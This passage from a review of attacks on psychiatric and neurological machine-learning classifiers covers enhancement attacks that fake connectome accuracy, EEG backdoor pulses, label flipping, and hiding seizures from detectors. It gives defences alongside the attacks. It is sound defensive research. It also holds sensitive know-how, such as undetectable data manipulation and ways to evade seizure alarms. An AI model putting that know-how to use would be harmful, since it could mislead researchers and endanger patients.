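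The attack was weaker against BrainNetCNN, a deep network designed for connectomes, raising its accuracy from 41.10% (worse than answering "no diagnosis" for everybody) to 79.31%. The team also repeated the attack on a larger dataset, the Philadelphia Neurodevelopmental Cohort, where the models predicted the sex of 1,126 people instead of a psychiatric diagnosis. The SVM's accuracy rose from 79.40% to 100% and the neural network's from 76.47% to 99.91%. The attack can therefore succeed despite a larger sample and a real difference between the groups.

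The changes can be this small because their effects add up. In the worked example of an evasion attack, 35,778 shifts of 0.02 moved a patient's logit by 0.72. An enhancement attacker instead alters everyone's data, raising the patients' logits and lowering the healthy people's. If each logit moves by 0.72, a gap of 1.44 opens between two groups that may not have differed at all. Training a model on the altered data can then produce new weights that exploit the gap even better.

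### Why cross-validation and data sharing don't expose it

Cross-validation catches a model that has memorised its training data, because such a model does badly on people it has never seen. It does not catch this manipulation, because the attacker has put a pattern in everyone's scans, including those in the test fold. A model that learns the pattern from 196 people will also detect it in the remaining 49, so in the statistical sense it has generalised correctly.

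Switching to another kind of classifier doesn't help much either. The team used one of their three models to alter the data, then retrained the other two on the altered data, and found that the attack transferred between all three. A reader who distrusts neural networks and runs a logistic regression instead would also see a large improvement.

Journals and funders often ask researchers to share data and code so that others can repeat the analysis. This stops researchers from making up an accuracy figure, which would otherwise be far easier than an enhancement attack, but it doesn't stop them from sharing the altered data. Anyone who runs the code on that data will get 99% accuracy, which may make the result more credible.

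Checking for ordinary mistakes won't reveal an enhancement attack either. Honest researchers often produce inflated results through leakage, and Rosenblatt, Tejavibulya and colleagues (2024), in *Data leakage inflates prediction performance in connectome-based machine learning models*, found that repeated scans of the same people are one of the worst causes. *Identifiability in Functional Connectivity May Unintentionally Inflate Prediction Results* (2023) reports that when several UK Biobank scans of one person were treated as scans of different people, a model trained on 50 people outperformed one trained correctly on 10,000. Treating segments of a single scan as different people distorted results for schizophrenia in the same way. A reviewer can find this kind of leak by reading how the code divides the data, but after an enhancement attack the published code divides the data properly,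 because the leak happened before the code ran.

The correlation of 0.99 between the altered and original scans is a looser standard of similarity than it sounds. If the changes are unrelated to the original values, their spread can be about a seventh of the original spread. If the entries of a connectome typically differ from their average by 0.2, for example, the attacker could change a typical entry by almost 0.03, more than the 0.02 that overturned a diagnosis in the worked example. In practice, this hardly matters, since an outsider has no original to compare with the altered version.

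An accuracy of 99% on 245 people should raise suspicion. *PsyDrift* (2026) cites an autism classifier that reached 82% on scans from sites it had not been trained on, and that classifier had only two answers to choose from, not four. Wu, Li and colleagues, in *The Challenges and Prospects of Brain-based Prediction of Behavior*, report that the highest accuracies tend to come from small samples. In large ones, the correlation between people's predicted and actual scores on psychological measures is usually only 0.2 to 0.4. But the attacker can choose a smaller step size λ to get a more believable result. An improvement from 50% to 65%, for example, would be publishable and would not stand out.

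Small samples make such modest fakes harder to recognise. *Cross-validation failure* (2017) reports that accuracies from small brain-imaging studies are very uncertain, and that the usual estimate of this uncertainty, based on the variation between folds, is much too low. If genuine results vary widely, a manipulated one can fall near the top of the range without looking unusual.

### Making one method beat another

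A researcher with a new method may only need it to be more accurate than competing methods. An ordinary enhancement attack doesn't achieve this because it helps every method. Rosenblatt and colleagues therefore looked for changes that would help a neural network but not an SVM.

Let g₁ be the gradient for the neural network and g₂ the gradient for the SVM. The attacker removes from g₁ whatever part of it points along g₂:

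g₁′ = g₁ − ((g₁ · g₂) / (g₂ · g₂)) g₂

The remainder, g₁′, is at right angles to g₂. This operation is called orthogonal projection. For example, in a connectome with only two connections, suppose g₁ is (3, 4) and g₂ is (1, 0). The part of g₁ that points along g₂ is (3, 0), which leaves g₁′ = (0, 4). A step in that direction changes only the second connection. This changes the neural network's output but not the SVM's, because the SVM gives the second connection no weight.

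Unfortunately for the attacker, this holds only for the SVM as it was when the attacker calculated the gradient. Anyone who receives the altered data will train a new SVM, and the new one can learn to use the second connection. The team therefore added an optional term that works against the SVM. They took the part of g₂ at right angles to g₁, called it g₂′, and changed each connectome to

x′ = x − λ(g₁′ − ηg₂′)

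The number η sets how strongly the attack suppresses the SVM. The two minus signs cancel, so the extra term moves the connectome in a direction that raises the SVM's loss. That direction is at right angles to g₁, so a small step hardly affects the neural network.

The neural network and the SVM performed equally well on the original data, but even with η set to 0, which leaves only the projection, the neural network reached 90.6% and the SVM 76.8%. The table gives this result and three others on the UCLA data, all with η at 0. Larger values of η lowered the SVM's score further.

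| Method the attack favours | Accuracy | Method it tries not to help | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Small neural network | 90.6% | SVM | 76.8% |
| Small neural network | 77.0% | Logistic regression | 62.3% |
| BrainNetCNN | 85.43% | Small neural network | 52.33% |
| Small neural network | 99.27% | BrainNetCNN | 80.16% |

The last two rows come from the same 245 people. The specialised deep network scores 33 points higher than the simple one with one set of alterations, but 19 points lower with another. Researchers could publish either version of the data as supporting evidence.

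The SVM still rose from 50% to 76.8%, so the projection limited the help it got from the altered data but didn't prevent it. The neural network probably kept its lead partly because its gradient can point in a different direction for each person. A linear model can detect a shift shared by everyone with the same diagnosis, but not one that depends on the rest of the person's connectome. Logistic regression, which is also linear, scored 77.8% on the data altered to favour the neural network over the SVM, almost the same as the SVM. An attacker who holds back one linear method therefore holds back the other without extra work. The algorithm has no way to hold back a range of different methods at once.

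A claim that one method outperforms another may be easier to fake convincingly than near-perfect diagnostic accuracy, because readers expect new methods to score a few points higher. Readers have some reason to be wary of such claims in brain imaging. Wu, Li and colleagues note that deep learning has often failed to outperform simpler models in this field, probably because the datasets are too small.

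### Faking a severity score

The same laboratory had earlier attacked models that predict a score instead of a diagnosis. In *Connectome-based machine learning models are vulnerable to subtle data manipulations* (*Patterns*, 2023), Rosenblatt, Rodriguez and colleagues used four large datasets of functional connectomes: the Philadelphia cohort, the Human Connectome Project, the Adolescent Brain Cognitive Development (ABCD) study and the Chinese SLIM dataset. None of the four is a dataset of psychiatric patients, so the results concern this type of data and not any diagnosis.

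This version of the enhancement attack needs no gradients. The attacker picks a pattern of connections and adds it to each person's connectome in proportion to the score the model is supposed to predict. The changes can be small. Suppose each connection has a standard deviation of 0.2 across people, and the attacker raises 1,000 of them by 0.02 for every standard deviation a person's score is above average, and lowers them at the same rate for scores below average. Each altered connection then has a correlation of only about 0.1 with the score, which would be unremarkable in a real dataset.

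But a model can average the thousand connections. If their natural variation is independent, it shrinks to 0.2 / √1,000 ≈ 0.006 in the average, while the planted 0.02 remains. The correlation between the average and the score is then about 0.95. Real connections vary together somewhat, so the natural variation would shrink less and the attacker would have to add more. Still, someone who inspected the connections one at a time would see very little.

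The original and altered connectomes again had a correlation of 0.99. Other analyses gave the same results as before the alteration, so a colleague who used the altered connectomes for a different purpose would find nothing odd.

### Attacks that lower accuracy

The *Patterns* study also tested adversarial noise, the kind of alteration used against eye photographs and heart recordings. The noise drastically reduced the models' performance, again with a correlation of 0.99 between the original and altered data. Manipulation can therefore raise or lower a connectome model's measured performance, though different people are likely to be behind each kind of attack. A dataset's owner gains from making a model look good, while evasion would suit someone who wants to change one patient's result and can edit the hospital's files.

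In *Graph Convolutional Network Adversarial Attack Method for Brain Disease Diagnosis*, Wang, Wen and colleagues (2022) tested an evasion attack on autism diagnosis. They used the Autism Brain Imaging Data Exchange (ABIDE), a public collection of scans from many sites, and attacked a graph convolutional network, a model that processes points and the links between them. In a common design for diagnosis, each point is a person, and links join people with similar scans and similar characteristics, such as age and sex. The model then classifies each person partly from the data of those linked to them.

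Wang and colleagues built such a network from brain scans and clinical characteristics, and attacked it with a perturbation rate of 10%. Its accuracy and its classification margin (the lead of the correct answer over the alternative) fell significantly, and the share of cases in which the attack changed the answer rose.

A rate of 10% measures how many things the attacker changes, not how far each one moves, so it can't be compared with an ε of 0.02. It isn't obviously small either, since 10% of the connections in a connectome the size of the UCLA ones would be almost 3,600. Graph networks may also allow an attack that other classifiers don't, because if the links depend on recorded characteristics, changing those records could alter a diagnosis without any change to the patient's scan.

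*Graph Neural Network Learning on the Pediatric Structural Connectome* applies FGSM to models that take maps of the brain's physical wiring as input, partly because sensitivity to an attack may indicate sensitivity to ordinary noise. In the worked example, however, random changes had far less effect than calculated ones, which is a reason to doubt this link.

### A backdoor from one site

*Data Poisoning Attack and Defenses in Connectome-Based Predictive Models* (Rosenblatt and Scheinost, 2022) tested a backdoor on connectomes from the ABCD study, which recruited children aged nine and ten at 21 sites across the United States. The study again tests an attack on this type of data, using children from the general population.

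They tried two defences, one of which was randomised discretisation. This method adds random noise to each value and then rounds it to one of a small number of levels, which often removes a faint trigger. It can also remove real differences between people, which is a serious drawback when the signs of a disorder are faint.

The other defence, leave-one-site-out ensemble detection, relies on such datasets being pooled from several sites. The developer trains several models, each on the data from all the sites but one. If one site has planted a backdoor, the model trained without that site's data should give a different output from the others whenever the trigger appears. With 21 sites of equal size, each model would lose less than 5% of its training data, so accuracy should fall only slightly. The method is less suited to detecting two sites that cooperate, because every model's training data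 would then include the trigger from at least one of them.

Both defences reduced the backdoor's effect, but neither prevented it completely. Comparing sites also does not protect against an enhancement attack by whoever assembles the whole dataset, because every site's data would contain the same pattern. Rosenblatt and Scheinost concluded that connectome models need defences before they are used in clinics.

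### How much access the attacker needs

An attacker who altered the raw scans instead of the finished connectomes would also have to make changes that survived the processing in between. Before calculating the UCLA connectomes, the team corrected for head movement, aligned each brain to a common map, removed unwanted influences and smoothed the signals over time.

That is only partly reassuring, because an attacker can follow gradients backwards through a correlation to the two time series behind it, and through many other processing steps. Han and colleagues solved a similar problem with heart recordings by including the smoothing in their search for an attack. A scan also gives an attacker many values to change, since 268 regions measured at 150 moments give 40,200 numbers, more than the 35,778 correlations calculated from them.

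The other common objection to laboratory attacks is that they assume unrealistic access. This objection is weaker here than elsewhere in medical machine learning, because the scientist who collected a study's scans can alter every scan along with its diagnosis in an afternoon, which an outsider would struggle to do. There is no evidence that anyone has done this. Rosenblatt and colleagues say that enhancement could become a major problem "if it is not already", but they cite no real case, and an altered connectome dataset would be hard to recognise.

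### Provenance tracking and replication

Since the altered data look normal, one remedy is provenance tracking, which records the original version of each file and the program that produced each later version. Rosenblatt and colleagues suggest DataLad, a free tool that does this for scientific data. If a laboratory publishes its raw scans with such a history, anyone can recalculate the connectomes and compare them with the published ones. If someone had used an enhancement attack on the finished connectomes, the two sets would not match.

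The team point out that a researcher can alter the data before the tracking begins. The history would then be complete and correct from that moment on, but it wouldn't show the alteration. The best place to start tracking is therefore the scanner, ideally with a copy sent to an archive outside the laboratory's control. This wouldn't stop someone from faking the scanning session itself, but it would rule out the easier attack of altering the scans afterwards.

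Rosenblatt and colleagues also wonder whether existing defences against adversarial examples could help, though they expect these to be less effective against someone who controls all the data. For linear models with two possible answers, the formula for adversarial training suggests a check, which they did not test. If the attacker changed no correlation by more than some amount a, the alteration raised a person's margin by at most a‖w‖₁. An evasion attack with a budget of ε = a lowers the margin by exactly that much, so anyone whom the model still classifies correctly under this attack would have been classified correctly from the original scan. Robust accuracy at that budget therefore can't exceed the same model's accuracy on the original data.

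A classifier whose accuracy fell from 99% to 50% under a tiny perturbation budget would therefore deserve a closer look, but the drop wouldn't prove fraud. The real signs of schizophrenia in a connectome may also consist of thousands of very small differences, and a classifier that relied on them would fail the same test even if its training data had not been manipulated.

Replication in independent data is the more dependable remedy. Scans collected by someone else don't contain the attacker's pattern, so a classifier trained on the altered UCLA data should fall back to about 50% accuracy on new patients. Even a small study could detect a drop that large, because with 50 new patients the margin of error for an accuracy near 50% is about 14 points.

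The second dataset has to be independent, though. An earlier version of the paper, *Enhancement attacks in biomedical machine learning*, described a further attack, left out of the published version, that raised accuracy by up to 38% when a model trained on one dataset was tested on another. Because such an attack is possible, results from two datasets are not necessarily two separate pieces of evidence. Data collected later by a different group are safer, because the attacker could neither alter them nor adjust the attack to suit them.

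Modest fakes are much harder to catch this way, because honest results often fail to replicate too. Wu, Li and colleagues found that most studies that tested their models on an outside group used fewer than 200 people. Many of these reported similar accuracy in the new group, but the two studies with about 1,000 outside participants both found a drop. Suppose a binary classifier is 70% accurate in the original data and 60% accurate in a new group of 100. The margin of error in the new group is about ten points, so chance could explain the whole difference. A different scanner or different patients could also explain it, so the drop would not be grounds for accusing the original researchers of manipulation.

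Large groups of patients are also hard to find. Wu, Li and colleagues point out that the biggest and best public brain-imaging datasets consist mainly of healthy people. MRI is expensive, so a replication large enough to detect a ten-point exaggeration might cost more than the study it was meant to check. The expense is still sensible if a hospital plans to use the classifier on patients, since the same study would show whether it works there.

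## Attacks on classifiers that read EEG

Most attacks on EEG classifiers come from research on brain-computer interfaces, which let people spell words or steer a wheelchair with their brain activity. Zhang and Wu (2019) were the first to attack the convolutional networks in these systems, in *On the Vulnerability of CNN Classifiers in EEG-Based BCIs*. Convolutional networks slide small filters along a signal and learn which patterns the filters should detect. Zhang and Wu attacked DeepCNN, ShallowCNN and EEGNet, which has only about 1,000 parameters.

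None of the three tasks was psychiatric. In the first, people watched images flash on a laptop, and the network had to tell whether each flash showed the image they were waiting for. The brain responds to an awaited image with a small wave called the P300, about 300 milliseconds later. In the second, the network judged from a person's reaction whether a spelling program had just made a mistake. In the third, it had to tell which of four movements the person was imagining.

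Zhang and Wu assumed that the attacker could insert a "jamming module" between preprocessing and the classifier. This is plausible because many systems send the preprocessed signal to a phone, a computer or the cloud. The module changed every voltage by ε, which was about a tenth of the signal's typical size in the first two tasks and a twentieth in the third. FGSM normally requires the correct label, but an attacker can't know which image the user is waiting for. Zhang and Wu therefore used the network's answer as the label and changed the signal to make that answer less likely.

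The attack reduced EEGNet's accuracy on the flashed images from 81.7% to 19.5%, while random changes of the same size left it at 81.6%. The attack probably reversed almost every answer. With only two possible answers, reversing all of them would also have corrected the 18.3% that EEGNet originally got wrong, leaving its accuracy at 18.3%.

The attack was less reliable when the attacker knew less. An attacker who had the training data but not the network had to guess the network's design and train a substitute. Attacks built on a substitute of the same design lowered EEGNet's accuracy to 23.4%, and those built on a DeepCNN lowered it to 28.3%, but those built on a ShallowCNN lowered it only to 67.5%. This may be because the perturbations for EEGNet were concentrated in slow waves of 3 to 5 cycles per second and DeepCNN's were similar, while ShallowCNN's were spread almost evenly over all frequencies.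 Zhang and Wu also tried an attacker without the training data, who sent recordings to the target and trained a substitute on its outputs. In the error-detection task, this attack lowered EEGNet's accuracy from 76.7% to 31.1% when the substitute was also an EEGNet, but only to 72.1% when it was a ShallowCNN.

Two common ways of processing EEG gave no protection against a white-box attacker. Averaging ten responses to the same image reduces noise, and it raised EEGNet's accuracy to 95.7%. An attack on the averaged signal cut this to 4.3%, which would be expected if the attack had reversed every answer. The other method converts the signal to a spectrogram, which shows the strength of each frequency over time, but an attacker can still compute the gradient through the conversion. Accuracy on imagined movements fell from 74.2% to 20.4%.

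### Why a live recording is harder to attack

Meng, Huang and colleagues (2020), in *EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces Are Vulnerable to Backdoor Attacks*, called these earlier attacks "mostly theoretical", although several of them had worked on the earlier attacks themselves. An attacker who interferes while the person is still wearing the electrodes faces at least four problems:

- **One trial.** The attacker fits the perturbation to one trial, which is the short stretch of EEG after a single flash. The next flash needs a new calculation.
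- **Particular channels.** Each electrode needs its own waveform, and the recordings of flashed images have 32 channels.
- **The start time.** A change intended for the fiftieth voltage in a trial may do nothing if it arrives at the sixtieth.
- **The future.** The gradient depends on the whole trial, including its last voltage. By the time the attacker knows what to add to the first voltage, the trial is over.

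Another difficulty is that the jamming module needs a gap between preprocessing and classification, which does not exist if one program does both.

These problems matter a good deal when EEG controls a wheelchair, but much less when it is used for diagnosis. A hospital can record a patient's EEG in the morning and analyse it in the afternoon, which gives someone with access to the file hours to calculate an attack. The file contains the complete signal from every channel, usually with the start of each trial marked. A psychiatric EEG may therefore be an easier target than a brain-computer interface for a hospital employee, though not for an outsider who can only interfere with the electrodes.

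### A backdoor made of short pulses

Meng's team avoided all four problems by planting a backdoor. Their trigger is a series of 0.02-second pulses, repeated every 0.2 seconds, which resembles ordinary electrical interference. The attacker adds the pulses to some training trials under one chosen label, and later to any recording that they want the classifier to give that label.

The attacker can use the same pulses for every trial and channel, and prepare them before the recording begins. The team also shifted the pulses by a random amount in each poisoned trial, so that the network would learn to recognise them whenever they started. The attack still succeeded far more often than it did on networks without a backdoor.

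In the main tests, the attacker added about one poisoned trial for every ten clean training trials, all from one person. For imagined movement, for example, the attacker added one volunteer's 160 trials to a training set of 1,664. The table shows the results for EEGNet with the strongest pulses. "Success" is the share of trials from the other class that EEGNet gave the attacker's label when the pulses were present.

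| Task | Normal accuracy, clean training | Normal accuracy, poisoned training | Success, clean training | Success, poisoned training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Error detection | 64.8% | 65.3% | 8.9% | 90.8% |
| Imagined movement | 62.9% | 62.1% | 5.0% | 86.6% |
| Flashed images | 66.8% | 66.5% | 0.7% | 98.4% |

Accuracy on normal trials hardly changed. The attack could also work with fewer poisoned trials. For flashed images, poisoning 1% of trials gave an average success rate of 80%, while the other two tasks required 6% to reach 60%.

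Pulse strength mattered more than the headline results suggest. The strongest pulses were 1% of the signal's typical variation for flashed images, but 150% for imagined movement. Meng and colleagues thought the poisoned recordings looked normal, and noted that users seldom inspect raw EEG. But a pulse larger than the signal's typical variation isn't a small perturbation. Pulses can also be too faint to work well. The faintest ones for flashed images succeeded only 5.8% of the time against EEGNet and lowered its normal accuracy from 66.7% to 56.3%. The network probably couldn't detect them, so the poisoned trials acted as ordinary mislabelled data.

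Many laboratories routinely subtract the average of all EEG channels from each channel, which removes a trigger pulse that is identical in every channel. The attacker can avoid this by adding the pulse to only some of the channels. If a tenth of them carry it, 90% of its height remains in those channels after the subtraction. Using fewer channels often worked better even without the subtraction. One target was an older method for classifying imagined movement, which combines channels with fixed weights before a logistic regression. The attack's success rate against it rose from 27% with the pulse in all channels to 87% with the pulse in a tenth of them.

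The team added all the pulses in software and left a test on real hardware for later. The success rates may not hold in such a test, since very few pulses had the intended effect in Ono and colleagues' experiment with a live heart recording.

### Filters and borrowed recordings

*Adversarial Filtering Based Evasion and Backdoor Attacks to EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and colleagues, 2024) describes a later backdoor that uses a preprocessing filter as its trigger. The filter slightly changes the voltage in each channel by mixing in voltages from the other channels. It uses only voltages from the same moment, so an attacker could in principle apply it to a live signal, but they would need to change the processing software.

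With 5% of the training trials poisoned, this backdoor succeeded at least about 90% of the time on people who were not in the training data. When the team trained and tested on one person at a time, it succeeded in the error-detection task only 46% of the time against EEGNet and 41% against DeepCNN. They attributed the difference to the much smaller training sets. They also optimised a filter for an evasion attack, without poisoning, and applying a single filter to all trials reduced the classifiers to roughly chance accuracy.

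Attackers can also poison shared EEG datasets. People's EEGs differ so much that a new user normally has to spend time calibrating the system, and developers shorten this by training on recordings from other people. *Active Poisoning* (Jiang, Meng and colleagues, 2024) assumes that an attacker publishes a poisoned dataset and waits for others to download it. When a randomly chosen 5% of the shared trials were poisoned, the pulse backdoor succeeded 83% of the time against EEGNet, averaged over four datasets, and 27% against ShallowCNN.

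They then chose the trials more carefully, picking ones that a model had confidently assigned to the other class and that differed from one another. Such a trial contradicts its new label, so the network probably has to rely on the pulses to predict that label. With the same number of poisoned trials, the attack's success rate rose to 93% for EEGNet and 62% for ShallowCNN.

Depression researchers reuse public EEG datasets too, and many of these are small. In a dataset of 53 people with equally long recordings, three people's recordings make up almost 6% of the data. Someone who prepared the files and labels for three participants would therefore control about as large a share of the data as these attacks required.

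### Flipped labels

An attacker who can change labels but not recordings has fewer options. *Explainable Data Poison Attacks on Human Emotion Evaluation Systems* (Zhang, Umar and colleagues, 2023) tested label flipping on recordings from 17 people wearing a headset with five electrodes. Each recording consisted of 25 numbers, the strength of five frequency bands at each electrode. The four labels were levels of risk that an employee might pose to an industrial site (normal, low, medium and high), not clinical states, although the paper calls the task emotion evaluation.

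The team tried one scheme that changed labels to "high risk" and another that moved each chosen label to the next level, with "high" becoming "low". The table gives the accuracy of six types of model under the second scheme, by the share of training labels the attacker changed.

| Model | 0% | 5% | 25% | 50% |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| AdaBoost | 99.7% | 96.8% | 76.5% | 57.7% |
| Extra Trees | 99.4% | 95.5% | 78.4% | 60.3% |
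| Random forest | 91.0% | 88.7% | 80.0% | 50.0% |
| XGBoost | 85.5% | 84.1% | 75.2% | 54.2% |
| Nearest neighbours | 80.7% | 79.4% | 68.4% | 50.0% |
| Multilayer perceptron | 76.1% | 43.6% | 39.7% | 34.8% |

The multilayer perceptron, a simple neural network, was the only model to fail when the attacker changed 5% of the labels, losing 33 points. The first four models, which combine many decision trees, lost no more than four points each at that level. Oddly, the perceptron lost only four more points when the share rose to 25%, so unstable training may have contributed as much to its failure as the changed labels.

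The accuracy of AdaBoost and Extra Trees fell by roughly the percentage of labels changed, as it would if they copied the label of the most similar training recording. Together with near-perfect scores on 17 people, this suggests leakage between the training and test data, so the two classifiers' apparent resistance to the attack might not hold for new people.

The comparison with the "high risk" scheme is probably unfair, although that scheme appears more damaging at 25%, where the random forest fell to 61%. AdaBoost's recall, the share of each level that it identified correctly, averaged 74.7% over the four levels at 25% and exactly 50% at 50%. Recall would fall to about these values if the attacker had relabelled one entire level and then a second, because a model cannot recognise a category that is missing from its training data.

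Zhang and colleagues also ranked the features by how much the random forest relied on them. Changing 5% of the labels to "high risk" hardly altered this ranking, so a developer who inspected it would probably not notice the attack. They did not test EEGNet or any other deep network that reads the raw signal.

### Attacks on seizure detectors

Epilepsy is a neurological disorder, not a psychiatric one, but a seizure detector is closer to a psychiatric classifier than a spelling program is. In *Perturbing BEAMs*, Yu, Qiu and colleagues (2023) used recordings of 22 children to attack networks that classify five-second pieces of EEG as seizures or ordinary activity. Some networks read the raw voltages, and others read brain activity maps, which are head-shaped pictures of how strong each frequency band is across the scalp.

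The conversion to maps blocks the gradient, so the team first calculated a change to the maps, then worked out the corresponding change in each frequency band at each electrode, and used those changes to build an altered EEG. The best attacks changed the answers of map-based networks about 80% of the time, but those of raw-signal networks about 1%.

Yu and colleagues also combined their method with an FGSM attack on the raw-signal networks. The altered recordings fooled those networks up to 64% of the time and still fooled the map-based ones up to 80% of the time, with no larger a total change to the recording than before. A hospital that ran both kinds of network and looked for disagreements could therefore detect the original attack but miss the combined one.

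Their results also show that a weak test can make a network look robust. A one-step attack on the maps reduced the accuracy of two purely convolutional networks to 12% and 9%, while two networks that also had a memory for earlier seconds kept 53% and 58%. The team then attacked the 58% network with a method that searched for a few electrodes and moments to alter, and spread any excess over the other electrodes. This reduced the network's accuracy to 15%.

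All these attacks used stored recordings, and the attacker had a copy of the model. The team did not check whether the changes to the recordings would remain after the usual preprocessing.

*RobustSeiz* (Mohammadi and Zarei, September 2026) is a broader audit of four seizure detectors. It used three public datasets and tested each detector only on data it had not been trained on. The tests included 30 kinds of ordinary disturbance, such as mains hum and lost electrodes, and six versions of FGSM, which changed each channel by 1%, 5% or 10% of its standard deviation to either hide seizures or cause false alarms.

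At 5%, the attack that hid seizures lowered the F1 score of SeizureTransformer, the largest detector, from 0.62 to about 0.06. On the same dataset, the share of seizures that EEGNet detected fell from 58% to 2%. The opposite attack multiplied false alarms by up to 34. One attack also increased SeizureTransformer's median delay in raising the alarm from 9 seconds after a seizure began to 71 seconds, for the seizures it still detected. Doctors treat a convulsive seizure as an emergency once it has lasted five minutes, so a delay of one minute is serious.

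Poor electrode contact did almost as much damage without any attacker. Slow noise of 200 microvolts reduced the share of seizures that SeizureTransformer detected from 57% to 6%, and EEGNet's from 58% to 3%. Both detectors divide each channel by its standard deviation over the whole recording. If the noise is r times as large as the EEG, this division shrinks the EEG by a further factor of

1 / √(1 + r²)

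Noise twice as large as the EEG reduces the EEG to 45% of its usual size. Filters later remove most of the noise, but the EEG stays too small for the detector to recognise a seizure. Someone who wanted to hide seizures could therefore try loosening the electrodes instead of calculating gradients. False alarms also fell, to 4% of their usual number, so staff would notice only that there were fewer alarms.

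High accuracy on clean recordings did not guarantee robustness. EventNet had the best F1 score on the largest group of patients, 0.71, but lost 0.43 under attack. EEGWaveNet lost at most 0.14, but its score was lower to begin with, and its final voting step may have kept the attacker from getting useful gradients. Mohammadi and Zarei used only a single step of FGSM, so a stronger attack could do more harm to any of the four detectors.

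To check whether the attacks made the detectors less certain, they ran two of them five times on the same recording, with random parts of the network switched off, and measured how often the runs agreed. In 16 of the 19 cases where FGSM clearly lowered these two detectors' F1 score, overall certainty did not change significantly, and in the other three it rose. But the false alarms that the stronger attacks caused appeared in only 1% to 11% of the runs, whereas natural ones usually appeared in at least three-quarters. Repeated runs might therefore expose a simple attack of this kind, though an attacker who knew about the check could look for false alarms that pass it.

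### Depression, schizophrenia and ADHD

None of these experiments attacked a classifier for depression, schizophrenia or ADHD, and published attacks on such EEG models seem to be rare at best. The main indirect evidence about their vulnerability is that psychiatric researchers use some of the same networks. In *An End-to-End Depression Recognition Method Based on EEGNet*, Liu, Chang and colleagues (2022) trained EEGNet on MODMA recordings from 24 people with depression and 29 without. Participants looked at pairs of faces, and the network classified each trial from half a second of EEG. The team tested each person with a model trained on the others, and 91% of trials were classified correctly when the pairs contained a happy and a neutral face.

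The basic method of attack also applies to this model. The model consists of the same operations as the EEGNet that Zhang and Wu attacked, so anyone with a copy can calculate its gradients. Each trial contains 128 × 125 = 16,000 voltages, about twice as many as in their flashed-image task, so small changes can add up across many inputs. A backdoor doesn't depend on what the labels mean, so a network that can learn to connect a pulse with "both feet" can probably also learn to connect it with "healthy".

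An attack's success rate on one dataset doesn't predict its success on another, even when both contain recordings of the same disorder. Mohammadi and Zarei tested one trained EEGNet on two epilepsy datasets with the same attack, a 1% change intended to cause false alarms. Its F1 score fell by 0.03 on one dataset and by 0.23 on the other. A depression model that uses EEGNet's design would have different weights, so it could be much more or much less vulnerable. An attacker also can't assume that a perturbation made for a spelling program will work on a depression model, because the substitute models in these experiments had all learned the same task as their targets.

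A diagnosis also concerns a person, while most of these success rates count single trials. Each participant in the depression study had 160 trials with happy faces. Suppose a clinic diagnosed depression whenever the network gave that answer for more than half of them. For people with depression, it did so in 86.5% of trials. If an attack turned a share s of those answers into "healthy" and left the others alone, the total share of "healthy" answers would be

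0.135 + 0.865 × s

This is more than half once s exceeds 0.42. For a typical patient, an attack that worked on 30% of trials would leave the diagnosis unchanged, while one that worked on 60% would change it. The combined diagnosis can therefore be more or less vulnerable than the success rate on single trials suggests.

Many depression classifiers don't use a convolutional network. Liu and colleagues list several that calculate features from the EEG and pass them to a simpler method such as nearest neighbours. Zhang and Wu took recordings altered to fool convolutional networks and tested them on an older method for averaged P300 signals. Its accuracy fell from 96% to between 72% and 87%, depending on which network they had used to make the alterations. This limited drop is weak evidence that older methods are safe, because the filters that Meng and colleagues optimised directly against such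 methods reduced their accuracy to chance as well.

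## Adversarial training of EEG classifiers

Adversarial training makes EEG networks much harder to fool, but it often makes them less accurate on ordinary recordings. As with the attacks, most of the evidence comes from brain-computer interfaces.

*Adversarial Training for the Adversarial Robustness of EEG-Based Brain-Computer Interfaces* (Li, Yu and colleagues, 2022) compared five versions of adversarial training on three large datasets, with three classifiers and three white-box attacks. Plain adversarial training, which only minimises the loss on attacked examples, gave promising results. Extra loss terms from computer-vision research did not carry over well to EEG.

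One likely reason is that EEG networks are often wrong. A common term of this kind penalises a network for changing its prediction when someone alters the input. This helps with photographs, where the prediction for the unaltered picture is usually right. But EEGNet, the small network that many of the attacks targeted, typically classifies only about 60% of trials correctly when people imagine one of four movements. In the other 40%, the term would push the network towards repeating its mistake on the altered trial, whereas plain adversarial training always uses the correct label.

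### Aligning the data before the attack

Conventional adversarial training usually lowers an EEG classifier's accuracy on clean data, as it did both in that comparison and in *Adversarial robustness benchmark for EEG-based brain-computer interfaces* (Meng, Jiang and Wu, 2023). Chen, Wang and Wu (2024) tried to avoid this loss in *Alignment-Based Adversarial Training (ABAT)*. They suspected that it came from the large differences in EEG between people, and between days for the same person.

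ABAT first reduces these differences with a method called Euclidean alignment. Let Xₙ be one trial, written as a table with a row for each electrode and a column for each moment. For the N trials of one session, the method calculates

R = (1/N) · (X₁X₁ᵀ + X₂X₂ᵀ + … + X_N X_Nᵀ)

and replaces each trial with

X̃ₙ = R^(−1/2) Xₙ

R measures how strong the signal is at each electrode and how closely the signals from each pair of electrodes rise and fall together. After the replacement, the signals from all electrodes have the same average strength, and no two are correlated on average. With a single electrode, the replacement divides the signal by its typical size, so two people whose voltages differ only by a factor of two end up with identical data. The calculation needs no labels, so a clinic could apply it to a new patient.

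ABAT then runs FGSM or PGD on the aligned trials, trains the network on the results, and repeats this 100 times. Alignment comes first because adversarial training trains the model to keep a safety margin around each trial. As the formula for the linear model showed, this makes a model worse if it can't yet separate the classes, and alignment makes them easier to separate. Alignment also makes the perturbation budget comparable across people, since without it the same change in voltage would be larger relative to a weak signal than to a strong one.

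The table shows EEGNet's accuracy at classifying four imagined movements, where guessing would give 25%. The team trained on each of the nine participants' first session and tested on a second session from another day. The attack was AutoAttack, a set of four attacks, including one that doesn't use gradients. The maximum size of the perturbation, ε, is given as a fraction of the signal's standard deviation.

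| Training | Clean | ε = 0.01 | ε = 0.03 | ε = 0.05 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary, not aligned | 60.8% | 35.6% | 7.3% | 0.9% |
| PGD with ε = 0.01, not aligned | 56.0% | 48.3% | 33.7% | 21.0% |
| Ordinary, aligned | 69.8% | 57.5% | 34.5% | 18.5% |
| ABAT, PGD with ε = 0.01 | 73.3% | 66.8% | 51.1% | 36.3% |
| ABAT, PGD with ε = 0.03 | 70.7% | 66.9% | 58.7% | 49.3% |
| ABAT, PGD with ε = 0.05 | 67.5% | 64.7% | 59.2% | 53.0% |

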